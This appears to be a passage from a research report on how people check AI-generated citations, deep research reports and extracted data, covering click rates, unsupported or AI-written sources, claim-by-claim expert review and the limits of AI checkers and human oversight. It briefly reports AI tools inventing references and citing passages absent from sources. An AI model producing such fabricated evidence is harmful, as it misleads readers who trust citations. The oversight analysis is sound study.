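| The reader opens the link | The reader sees that the sentence has a link and moves on |
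| The source exists | The link leads to an error page |
| It is the work named | The link leads to a trial of something else |
| It contains the claim | The trial tested text reminders but found a 15% drop at another hospital |
| It is reliable | A blog post gives the figure of 18%, but a language model invented it |

Readers who open a link can tell something is wrong if the page is missing, the article is the wrong one, or the figure is different. An unreliable source that repeats the false claim is more dangerous because it seems to confirm the claim to readers who check.

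### How often people open the links

People rarely open the source links in AI answers. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary results. People clicked a source link in the overview on about 1% of visits to these pages. The researchers counted only the first three links in each overview, so the real rate may be a little higher.

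People doing research click source links more often, but still seldom. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 200,000 queries to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. One of its tools writes reports that answer scientific questions, and another lists relevant papers.

Some experiments found higher click rates, perhaps because judging the answers was the participants' main task. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated how far they trusted the answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people were given hard factual questions and a model's answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization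 of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, and they clicked most often with ChatGPT.

| Study | Setting | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, 2025 | Clicking one of the first three sources | About 1% of visits |
| Haddad and colleagues | Asta's reports, 2025 | Clicking through to a paper's page | 3.8–5.5% of reports |
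| Haddad and colleagues | Asta's lists of papers, 2025 | Clicking through to a paper's page | At least 15% of lists |
| Ding and colleagues | Own questions, 2024 | Hovering over a citation to see its web address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | ChatGPT answers, 2025 models | Clicking a reference | About 12% |
| Kim and colleagues | Hard factual questions, 2024 | Clicking at least one source | 25.8% of answers with sources |

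People varied widely around these averages. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong about three of the questions. Participants were free to look anything up. Again, some always checked and others never did, depending more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the answer they were given.

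There is also little sign that people open links more often where errors are likely. Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source for 25.0% of the wrong answers and 26.6% of the right ones. Asta users clicked through to a paper from 5.5% of the reports a language model rated high quality and 3.8% of those it rated low quality. They may have clicked because a report made them want to read more, rather than because they doubted it.

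In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers who used AI tools said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. People may underreport this, so the true share could be higher.

### Links to good sources improve judgement

Kim and colleagues tested whether links help people reject wrong answers. Each participant answered eight questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta gave the wrong answer to half of them. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations post hoc, after the researchers told it which answer to defend.

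The table shows how often people gave a different answer from Theta's, and the d′ and c calculated from those rates. A positive c again means that people leaned towards accepting answers.

| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected (H) | Right answers rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
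| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

When people saw only the answer, they rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, so d′ was negative. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The negative d′ comes from this choice of questions and does not mean that people usually do worse than guessing.

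Links without an explanation raised d′ by about 0.5 and barely changed c, because people rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones. Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept an answer. When Theta's answer had both, people rejected only 23.1% of the wrong answers, so adding the explanation removed most of the links' benefit for catching errors.

Opening the links seems to help people tell wrong answers from right ones. When people opened at least one link, they rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers and 18.3% of the right ones, a d′ of about 0.6. When they had links but opened none, they rejected 24.2% of the wrong answers and 25.2% of the right ones, a d′ of about zero. People chose for themselves whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect who clicked. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on each question.

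People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The links all led to real pages about the right subject, but the researchers had picked three at random from the five to ten that the AI search engine Perplexity offered for each question. Some of those pages may not have contained the answer, and on others people may have missed the relevant line. Links also made people more confident. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people rated their confidence in their final answer at 5.43 out of 7 with links and 4.92 without, although most of those answers were wrong in both cases.

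Contradictions within an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with such explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. This result is based on only three questions.

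### Irrelevant links can still raise trust

Kim and colleagues tested links to real, relevant sources. Ding and colleagues also tested mismatched ones. Their website sent each participant's question to GPT-4 and cut the answer to three sentences. Some participants saw the answer alone, while others saw it with one or five numbered citations. For about half of those with citations, the website replaced the proper sources with ones from earlier participants' questions.

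Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust more. Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one. People hovered over a citation in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, so most of the effect must have come from seeing that a citation was there.

The advantage of a random citation disappeared when people checked it. People who hovered over one rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In general, people gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. They may have lost trust when they saw the web address, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

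This experiment measured trust but not whether the answers were true, so it can't show how many errors people missed. It does show how a bad link could mislead readers. The link would raise trust as if the source were good, but a reader who never opened it would be no better at telling true claims from false ones. Kim and colleagues warn of the same risk.

### Whether the source exists and supports the claim

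Language models often invent references when they write them from memory, but search makes this less likely. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared the pages chatbots cited with the pages their searches returned. About 95% of the web addresses ChatGPT cited in recorded conversations were among its search results. In controlled tests, all 6,790 addresses cited by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 526 of the 534 cited by GPT-5.3-chat were among their search results. An address from outside the search results is not necessarily invented, since the user may have supplied it. A real address can also lead to the wrong work, as it did in some of the fabricated citations in the NeurIPS audit.

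A more common failure is citing a real source that does not support the claim. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, October 2025) measured this in 100 reports from each of four "deep research" products, which search the web and write long reports. A language model compared every claim with each source cited for it and scored the pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none.

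The researchers report the share of pairs with full support and the average score. Readers can calculate the other two shares from these figures, because the average score equals the share with full support minus the share with no support.

| Product | Pairs per report | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 109 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 117 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
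| Perplexity | 25 | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 78 | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI's product had the largest share of fully supported claims, but also the largest share with no support. Its average report would contain about 24 claim–source pairs in which the source did not support the claim at all, compared with about 7 for Gemini. Which product is better depends on whether a reader minds partial support, such as a source that gives a similar figure for a different group of patients.

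The ranking is uncertain. The model's average score for a report differed from that of human experts by 0.29 points, more than the 0.13 points between the best and worst products. The researchers had adjusted the model's instructions to match the experts on the same reports, all of which came from Qwen. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen. The products are more than a year old, and their successors may cite more accurately.

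Human authors make similar mistakes. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a 2017 review by Mogull, which combined 15 studies and estimated that 14.5% of citations in scholarly papers misreport the source (95% interval 10.5 to 18.6%). Most of these are serious errors, in which the source contradicts the claim, doesn't support it or is unrelated to it. The deep research figures are based on different definitions, so they don't show whether AI reports cite sources more or less accurately than human ones.

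A chatbot that cites sources more often is not always more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six chatbots about the news and told them to cite their sources. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but answered 93.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a link between citing and accuracy.

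### Sources that AI wrote

A source can support a claim and still be out of date, mistaken or written by a language model. In *Synthetic Sources?*, an audit from May 2026, Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers' software could read the text of 19,154 of them, and Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, classified about 16% of these as AI-generated.

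Pangram flagged about 27% of Copilot's sources as AI-generated, 15% of Gemini's, 8% of Perplexity's and 7% of ChatGPT's. These are percentages of all the sources each product cited, including those Pangram could not read. By topic, the share was highest for health, at 16.3%, although the paper's summary lists the environment as highest.

The true share of AI-written sources could be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 that the researchers had generated with AI. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written sources that were cited, their share among readable sources would be about 23%. That estimate assumes that AI wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers could not confirm.

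A page written by a language model may contain hallucinations of its own, so its agreement with a chatbot is weaker evidence than the agreement of an independent expert. AI-generated text is not necessarily false, and some of these pages may have had a careful human editor. One site with 28 such pages in the audit, factually.co, is a self-described AI-powered research tool whose homepage includes the admission "Accuracy is hard."

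Searching more widely does not always solve this. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, in which people who searched online to check false or misleading news articles became 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. In Yazan and colleagues' own experiment, people who consulted another AI system answered more accurately, but using web search did not predict higher accuracy. The researchers had planted the chatbot's errors, however, so another AI system was unlikely to repeat them. In ordinary use, two models may make the same mistake.

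### Citations added after the sentence

Readers may assume that a cited source is where the model got its information. One participant in a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues took a citation to mean "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". Some systems do search first and write from what they find, but others write the answer and then look for something to cite.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) compares citing sources while writing an answer with adding them afterward, and includes instructions for a model to answer the question first and then insert numbered citations. Ding and colleagues' website also added citations afterward, by sending GPT-4's finished answer to Google and attaching the top results. Kim and colleagues added Perplexity's links to text from ChatGPT. In both experiments, the citations played no part in producing the text, and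 nothing on the screen told participants this.

A citation added afterwards resembles a post-hoc explanation, except that a reader can check whether the source supports the claim. If a reliable article does support it, the truth of the claim doesn't depend on when the model found the article. But support found afterwards is weaker evidence, because a system that searches for agreement can often find it for false claims too.

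Suppose 1 claim in 20 is false, and a search finds a supporting page for 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, finding a page lowers the probability that a claim is false from 5% to 1.7%. If the system searches harder and accepts weaker sources, it might find pages for 80% of the false claims and still 90% of the true ones. Finding a page then lowers the probability only to 4.5%, so it is almost no evidence that the claim is true. The reader would learn more by checking how reliable the source is, or by looking for sources that disagree, than by confirming that the page contains the claim.

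### Reading the evidence instead of the model's account

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) shows what people gain from reading sources directly. In the experiment, 80 people each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half of the claims were true. Some participants saw ten Wikipedia passages, averaging 188 words each, and others saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, which had received the same passages. The explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

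Overall, people judged 73% of the claims correctly with the passages, 74% with an explanation and 59% with neither. They took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the passages. Accuracy with passages and with explanations differed more when the results were split by whether GPT-3.5 was right.

| What people saw | Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
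|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than those who saw only the claim. Adding the passages did not clearly fix this. People who saw both the explanation and the passages judged 43% of these claims correctly, compared with 54% for those who saw the passages alone. With only 16 people per group, this difference could be chance. The people who saw both spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they probably read the passages, but the explanation may have shaped how they read them.

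Today's models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, which makes explanations more useful relative to passages. If the explanations were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would judge about 84% of the claims correctly with an explanation and 78% with the passages. But they would still accept about two thirds of the model's wrong verdicts, so the remaining errors would be no easier to catch.

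### Links to a passage

Most links lead to a whole document, so the reader has to find the relevant part. A system can instead show the passage itself. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) describes six ways of presenting evidence, including numbered citations, retrieved passages and word-for-word quotations.

Some evidence suggests that people use passages when they have them. A citation in one of Asta's reports opens a card with excerpts from the paper that support the claim. Haddad and colleagues found that users clicked these citations 27% more often by their fourth query than on their first. Because users can read an excerpt without leaving the report, the low rate of clicks through to papers understates how often they look at evidence. But users who stayed for four queries may also have learned to use the tool in general, and the records do not show whether reading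 the excerpts helped anyone catch an error.

*PaperTrail* (2026) compared the two kinds of link more directly. Twenty-six researchers worked with AI answers to questions about scholarly papers, sometimes with ordinary citations and sometimes with a display that matched each claim to evidence in the source. They trusted the answers less with the detailed display, but edited the text in much the same way. The study attributes this to time pressure, system delays and a complicated interface.

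A cited passage also does not settle by itself whether a claim is right. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), people and GPT-5.4 gave each citation one rating for its relevance to the claim and another for whether it supported the claim. The earlier trial in the hospital example, for instance, is relevant to the report's figure but does not support it. When raters disagreed, they were most often one point apart, so they could differ over how well the evidence supported a claim even when they could see it.

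Software could make this comparison for the reader. Some peer reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) thought AI summaries of cited work would help them check citations they now skip, but were unsure whether to trust the AI's verdicts. An excerpt selected by a model can also mislead, because it may leave out an adjacent sentence that limits the finding to a small group of patients. A reader who sees only the excerpt would have no reason to look for that sentence.

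## Checking a research report claim by claim

Someone who reads a report as a whole has to choose which claims to check, and readers tend to choose badly. A reviewer who takes one claim at a time and looks for evidence before judging it relies less on first impressions. But the reviewer still has to recognise an error even with the evidence available, and few people have time to check every claim in a long report.

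### Specialists in their own fields

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well specialists check claims from deep research reports. The specialists were PhD students with first-author, peer-reviewed publications in fields such as control theory, education and public health. Each wrote six research questions on their own subject. Deep research systems from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project answered two questions each, and the specialist chose the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The test covered 15 reports, which implies there were only five specialists.

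The researchers drew about 40 claims from each report, favouring those that mattered to its conclusions and those that an automatic checker flagged as doubtful. The specialists had to judge whether the wider literature supported each claim, not just whether the cited source did. A sentence counted as supported only if every part of it was supported.

The 621 claims included 143 hidden tests whose answers the researchers knew. They had altered 120 of these to contain the kinds of error real systems make, such as crediting a finding to the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were narrow, true statements, such as a specific statistic. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and that their full payment depended on passing them. They judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence.

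More than four in five hidden claims were unsupported, so the score, which corresponds to 87 correct verdicts, mainly reflects missed errors. If the specialists were right about all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53%. If they were wrong about all 23, they caught 87, or 73%. If they wrongly flagged a more realistic 10% of the true claims, they caught about 55% of the errors.

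The paper does not report the false-alarm rate, so we cannot tell from the score how well the specialists distinguished errors from sound claims. Someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, and someone who flagged two thirds of the claims at random would have scored about 61%. Even so, specialists with a list of individual claims, a literature to search and a reason to try hard missed at least a quarter of the errors.

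### Ruling on disputes with an AI checker

Huang and colleagues then had the same specialists review their verdicts against those of an AI checker, which examined each claim and gave evidence for its verdict. Where the two disagreed, the specialist compared their arguments and changed their own verdict only if the checker had stronger evidence. The revised verdicts became the starting point for the next round, which used a better checker. The specialists did not know how good each checker was, and the researchers told them that both they and the checkers made mistakes.

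| Round | AI checker | Hidden claims judged correctly | Claims needing a specialist's work | Share of specialists' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 2 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 4 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The paper also breaks down how verdicts changed after specialists saw a checker's answer. Its percentages match the second round and correspond to these counts:

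| Specialist alone | Checker | Hidden claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted 80% of the checker's good corrections and only 17% of its bad ones, so they were not simply deferring to it. With the checker, the specialists judged 115 claims correctly, compared with 104 for the checker alone and 87 for the specialists alone. This result was better than in most of the experiments where people read a model's reasoning, possibly because the specialists had searched for evidence and committed to a verdict before they saw the checker's.

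The full rise to 90.9% has several possible causes. The checker improved each time, and the specialists returned to the same claims with more time and more knowledge of the literature. No comparison group re-examined its own verdicts without a checker, so the experiment cannot separate these effects. The specialists could also have scored higher by becoming more suspicious, because so many of the hidden claims were false. When Huang and colleagues replaced the specialists with AI agents, having the agents rule on disputes also gave better results than the audited checker alone, so part of the gain may come from combining any two sets of evidence.

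The procedure also requires people to settle most of the disputes. In a simulation, accuracy reached 76.2% by the last round when specialists ruled on a quarter of the disputes, and 89.5% when they ruled on three quarters.

### What a sample can find

Most readers will check only some of a report's claims. If a share p of the claims are fabricated and the reviewer recognises a fabrication with probability H, then the chance of finding at least one among n randomly chosen claims is

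1 − (1 − pH)ⁿ

Suppose 6 of a report's 200 claims (3%) are fabricated, and a reviewer checks 40. If the reviewer detects 60% of the fabrications they check, roughly the rate of the unaided specialists, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.03 × 0.6)⁴⁰, or about 52%. With a 90% detection rate, the chance is about 67%. (The formula treats each draw as independent. With exactly six fabrications, the true chances are two or three points higher.) Better detection helps only modestly because the sample often contains few fabrications or none.

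Finding no errors in a sample of claims is only weak evidence that the whole report is accurate. If a reviewer who catches every fabrication checks 40 claims and finds none fabricated, up to 7% of the report's claims could still be fabricated, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If the reviewer catches only 60% of fabrications, the limit rises to 12%, or 24 claims in a report of 200.

Some researchers have set formal rules for checking a sample. *Protocol for a core outcome set for pharmacological treatments in hospitalised patients* describes a review in which an AI tool copies data from published studies. Two people will check at least 200 randomly chosen items, or 10% of the total if that is more. They will accept the tool's work if the error rate they find is at most 5% and the upper end of its 95% interval is at most 8%. This rule assumes that the checkers notice every error. If 8%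 of the items were wrong and the checkers noticed 60% of those errors, they would typically find an error rate of 4.8%, with an upper limit of 7.8%, and accept the data.

Checking every claim in a report takes a long time. Huang and colleagues report more than 400 hours of expert work on 944 claims, including 323 that their own annotators checked. If about two thirds of that time went to first verdicts, as it did in the main test, each verdict took roughly 17 minutes. Some hard claims took hours. A report with 200 claims would take about 57 hours at 17 minutes per claim, or 10 hours at three minutes per claim, which may be enough to look up a simple fact.

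Reviewers can find more errors in less time if they start with the claims that an AI checker flags. The published results imply that DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 flagged about 80% of the unsupported claims and 8% of the supported ones. In the report with six fabrications, it would flag about 20 claims, including 5 of the fabrications. The table compares checking these claims with checking a random sample or the whole report.

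| Claims checked | Fabrications found, H = 60% | Fabrications found, H = 90% | Hours at 3 minutes each | Hours at 17 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 at random | 0.7 of 6 | 1.1 of 6 | 2 | 11 |
| About 20 flagged by the checker | 2.9 of 6 | 4.3 of 6 | 1 | 6 |
| All 200 | 3.6 of 6 | 5.4 of 6 | 10 | 57 |

The row for flagged claims is optimistic because the specialists had accepted many of the checker's own corrections into the answer key, which inflates its score. The calculation also assumes that specialists are as good at recognising the errors the checker finds as they are at recognising other errors. A sensible reviewer would also check some random claims, because the flagged ones reveal nothing about what the checker misses. Even a reviewer who examined all 200 claims, with a 90% chance of detecting each fabrication, would catch all six only 53% of the time.

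### Checking data for systematic reviews

Researchers already check AI output item by item when they prepare systematic reviews, which combine the studies on a question. This requires data extraction, which means copying details such as the number of patients and the results from each study into a table. Each entry has a known source, so it should be easier to verify than a claim in a deep research report. A wrong result can distort the combined estimate, and the guidelines in *GUEST* (2026) point out that mistakes are hard to detect later.

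The best evidence comes from six real reviews. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction by Claude followed by a human check with extraction by people alone, across 63 studies containing 9,341 data items.

| | Claude with a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items extracted correctly | 91.0% | 89.0% |
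| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of available data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted values that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The AI-assisted method was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Its error rate still amounts to about 13 wrong or missing items per study, including nearly four major errors. Most of these were probably omissions, since missed items were the most common error in both methods and nearly all the values that reviewers recorded were right.

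This trial measured the quality of the finished data, not how many of Claude's errors the reviewers caught. If Claude's first extraction had been 91% accurate, reviewers who changed nothing would have produced the same result. The trial also used old versions of Claude, the newest being 3.5 Sonnet. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* describes a similar comparison, but with only two participants. In *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction*, Peng, Fan and colleagues (2025) set out a randomised trial in which some participants check an AI's extraction and others work in human pairs. They planned to publish the results in 2026. Their trial will also compare final accuracy, so it may not show how many AI errors people miss.

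Crowdworkers in *Bias in the Loop* did a simpler version of this task, checking suggested figures against tables of emissions data. They caught 82% of the planted errors that changed the digits and about 77% of those that used a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions, even though the instructions were on the screen.

That pattern suggests that having the source beside the claim helps most when the reader only has to match two numbers, and less when the reader has to understand what the number means. The same difficulty caused false alarms. 79% of people rejected a correct figure that depended on a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

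A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, but it was only £0.75, and a researcher may care more about their own review than a crowdworker does about a stranger's table. Participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong were no better at catching later mistakes than those whose first three were all right. People spent about 55 seconds on each table whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

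### Reviewing papers with the evidence laid out

Claim-by-claim evidence may also make peer review faster. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that lists a paper's claims, gathers evidence on each and, where possible, runs the code. Ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience assessed 36 papers. Three different students reviewed each paper, one without help, one with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and one with FactReview.

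| Help | Known issues found per paper | Minutes per paper | Minutes per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 | 17.1 |
| Codex | 7.1 | 33.7 | 4.7 |
| FactReview | 9.4 | 24.8 | 2.6 |

Reviewers found two thirds more issues with FactReview than without it, in about a quarter of the time, though the comparison does not include how many false alarms they accepted. FactReview covered 77.2% of the confirmed issues that people had found themselves, so someone who reads only its findings would miss some problems that an unaided reviewer might notice. Participants also examined findings that were missing from the human reports and accepted 84.6% of them.

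### Coding interviews

Qualitative coding is harder to check because it often has no single right answer. Researchers label passages in interviews or conversations by theme, such as "vaccine hesitancy". *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 people in which labels suggested by a model strongly influenced the labels people chose. The suggestions did not save time, but people felt more confident in their work.

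The experiment measured how far people followed the suggestions, not how many errors they missed. When Schroeder and colleagues scored the models against labels from people who had seen the suggestions, the models' measured performance rose significantly. Human review can therefore overstate a model's accuracy if reviewers see its suggestions first. A reviewer who wants an independent test should label some passages before seeing the AI's labels.

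Agreement with human coders is also an imperfect test of a model's coding. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert who did not know who had done the coding preferred the human version 51.5% of the time and the model's version 48.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. For some themes, human coders agreed with one another but the expert preferred the model's interpretation. Fifteen other themes required human expertise. When a researcher and a model disagree, either may therefore be wrong, or they may just have different interpretations.

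### Blind spots in AI checkers

An AI checker can help direct human attention, but it can also confidently approve bad data. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of extracted data and asked a model to check it against the original articles. The model caught 2 of 61 errors: one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four irrelevant passages. It missed all seven wrong descriptions of a study's objective and all 40 cells the researchers had filled by swapping rows or columns. It also gave page numbers for many of the false entries, including two passages that did not come from the articles.

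Newer checkers do much better, as DeepFact-Eval shows, but this failure is relevant to a common recommendation. The *GUEST* guidelines advise researchers to have tools supply a quotation and page reference for each value. Such references help only if someone opens the page or software confirms that the quotation is there.

*EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts clinical trial data and attaches a page and quotation to every value it accepts. A second reading by another AI agent reproduced 98.9% of these values, yet overall accuracy was 91.7%. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have been missing values or ones that both readings got wrong. A stricter version rejected any value the second agent could not reproduce, but 53% of the values it removed were correct. Disagreement between agents was more useful for deciding what a person should check. Reviewing the disputed cells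 first, and then those that both extraction agents had left blank, found errors faster than reviewing cells at random.

A model may also miss another model's errors because it would make the same ones, especially if both learned from similar data. DeepFact cannot measure this risk well because people planted most of the known errors. In that test, the specialist and the first checker were both wrong about 16 claims, close to the 15 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. An AI checker's mistakes might overlap more with those of the AI that wrote the report.

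The best protection against an error that both models miss is a different kind of evidence. To check a claim about an experiment, a reviewer can rerun the code or compare the figure with a software-recorded activity log. To check a claim about earlier research, they can read the source. An explanation that either model writes afterward offers little protection, because it may repeat the same mistake more convincingly.

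For some checks, an automated reviewer may be safer than a person. *One note in three* (2026) cites a company's study of clinicians who reviewed medical notes that AI scribes had written from recorded consultations. Without help, the clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. If the automated findings were right, the clinicians missed errors in most of the faulty notes. However, the company had an interest in its reviewer's success, and some of the extra findings may have been false alarms.

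### Claims that have no source

Many checks compare each claim with the source cited for it, so they skip claims without a citation, which can include a report's most important conclusions. Suppose one trial shows that text reminders work well for young adults, and another shows that older patients miss the most appointments. A report that cites both might conclude that reminders work best for the patients who miss the most appointments. Both links would lead to sound papers, but neither paper would support the conclusion.

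When an argument combines claims from several articles, source links help a reviewer check each claim but not the inference drawn from them. A reasoning trace may show how the model made that inference, if the trace is faithful and the product displays it. An activity log can list the articles the agent opened, but the reviewer still has to read them together to judge whether they support the conclusion.

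Software can do some of this reading. Huang and colleagues tested older fact-checking programs that compare claims with short extracts from search results, and the best reached 58.5% accuracy. DeepFact-Eval, which reads whole documents and uses follow-up questions to examine each one, reached 83.4% with the same underlying model, GPT-4.1. The older programs often labeled true claims unsupported because no single extract contained all the evidence.

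### What the report leaves out

A list of claims contains only what the report includes, so a reviewer could verify every claim and still not know that the agent ignored a large trial with the opposite result. This is a practical problem, since missing items outnumbered every other type of error in the systematic-review data, even after a human check.

An activity log helps if the agent found the trial and left it out, or ran an analysis and didn't report it. Neither the log nor the links can reveal a trial that the agent never found. To find one, the reviewer needs to search separately, ideally without starting from the report's wording. A two-sided explanation might prompt the reader to look for contrary evidence, but a model can write one without knowing about the missing trial.

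A fixed form also makes some omissions visible. A table with a column for side effects has an empty cell if the agent found none, whereas a paragraph can leave out side effects without looking incomplete. The person who designs the form still has to know what to include.

### Too few specialists

Checking difficult claims requires expertise in the report's specific topic, which a reviewer's job title doesn't guarantee. In a pilot for DeepFact, a researcher who specialised in reinforcement learning for language models was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report about models that retrieve documents. Senior academics were often less alert to fine details than PhD students who were still reading the latest papers. Reviewers also lost concentration during long reports.

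A second reviewer did not necessarily help. When their specialty was slightly different, they often deferred to the first reviewer, which increased agreement but not accuracy. Giving each person a separate set of claims would cover more of the report, but no claim would get a second opinion.

Records can free specialists for the work that needs their expertise. A research assistant can check a copied figure against a passage from the source, and software can use a well-organised activity log to match many results to the runs that produced them. But a non-specialist cannot judge from these aids whether the method was sound, as in the case of the agent that grouped genes by the first letters of their names. A reasoning trace is also a poor substitute for expertise, as the exam-problem experiment showed.

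### How much human oversight to require

Researchers disagree about how much of this work people should keep. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey what agents can do without human judgement and how a reviewer would know. They argue that whether a result counts should depend on a check outside the model wherever one exists, such as a proof checker in mathematics or a laboratory measurement in chemistry. They cite the makers of ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

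Much research has no such external check, which makes it harder to decide what role people should play. The survey cites Bisht and colleagues, who consider today's agents capable co-scientists but unsuited to autonomous discovery, partly because the agents lack practical laboratory knowledge and are biased in the problems they choose. On that view, a researcher should stay involved throughout, not just approve the final report. Huang and colleagues plan to delegate more, letting AI agents settle most future disputes over their collection of claims. Specialists would return for periodic tests and whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

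The disagreement is partly about whether AI checkers make different mistakes from the systems they check. If they do, several agents could remove most errors and leave people a manageable number of disputes. Otherwise, the agents will agree on some false claims, and people won't see a dispute to settle. Hidden test claims can reveal some of these failures, but only the kinds the test's designers thought to include.

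Either approach needs records that developers often withhold. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them, but execution traces or random seeds (the numbers needed to repeat a run exactly) for only 38%. They propose a checklist on which developers would disclose these records, how they selected the reported results and where people intervened. The last item matters because "human-reviewed" could mean that a specialist checked every claim or that someone read the abstract.
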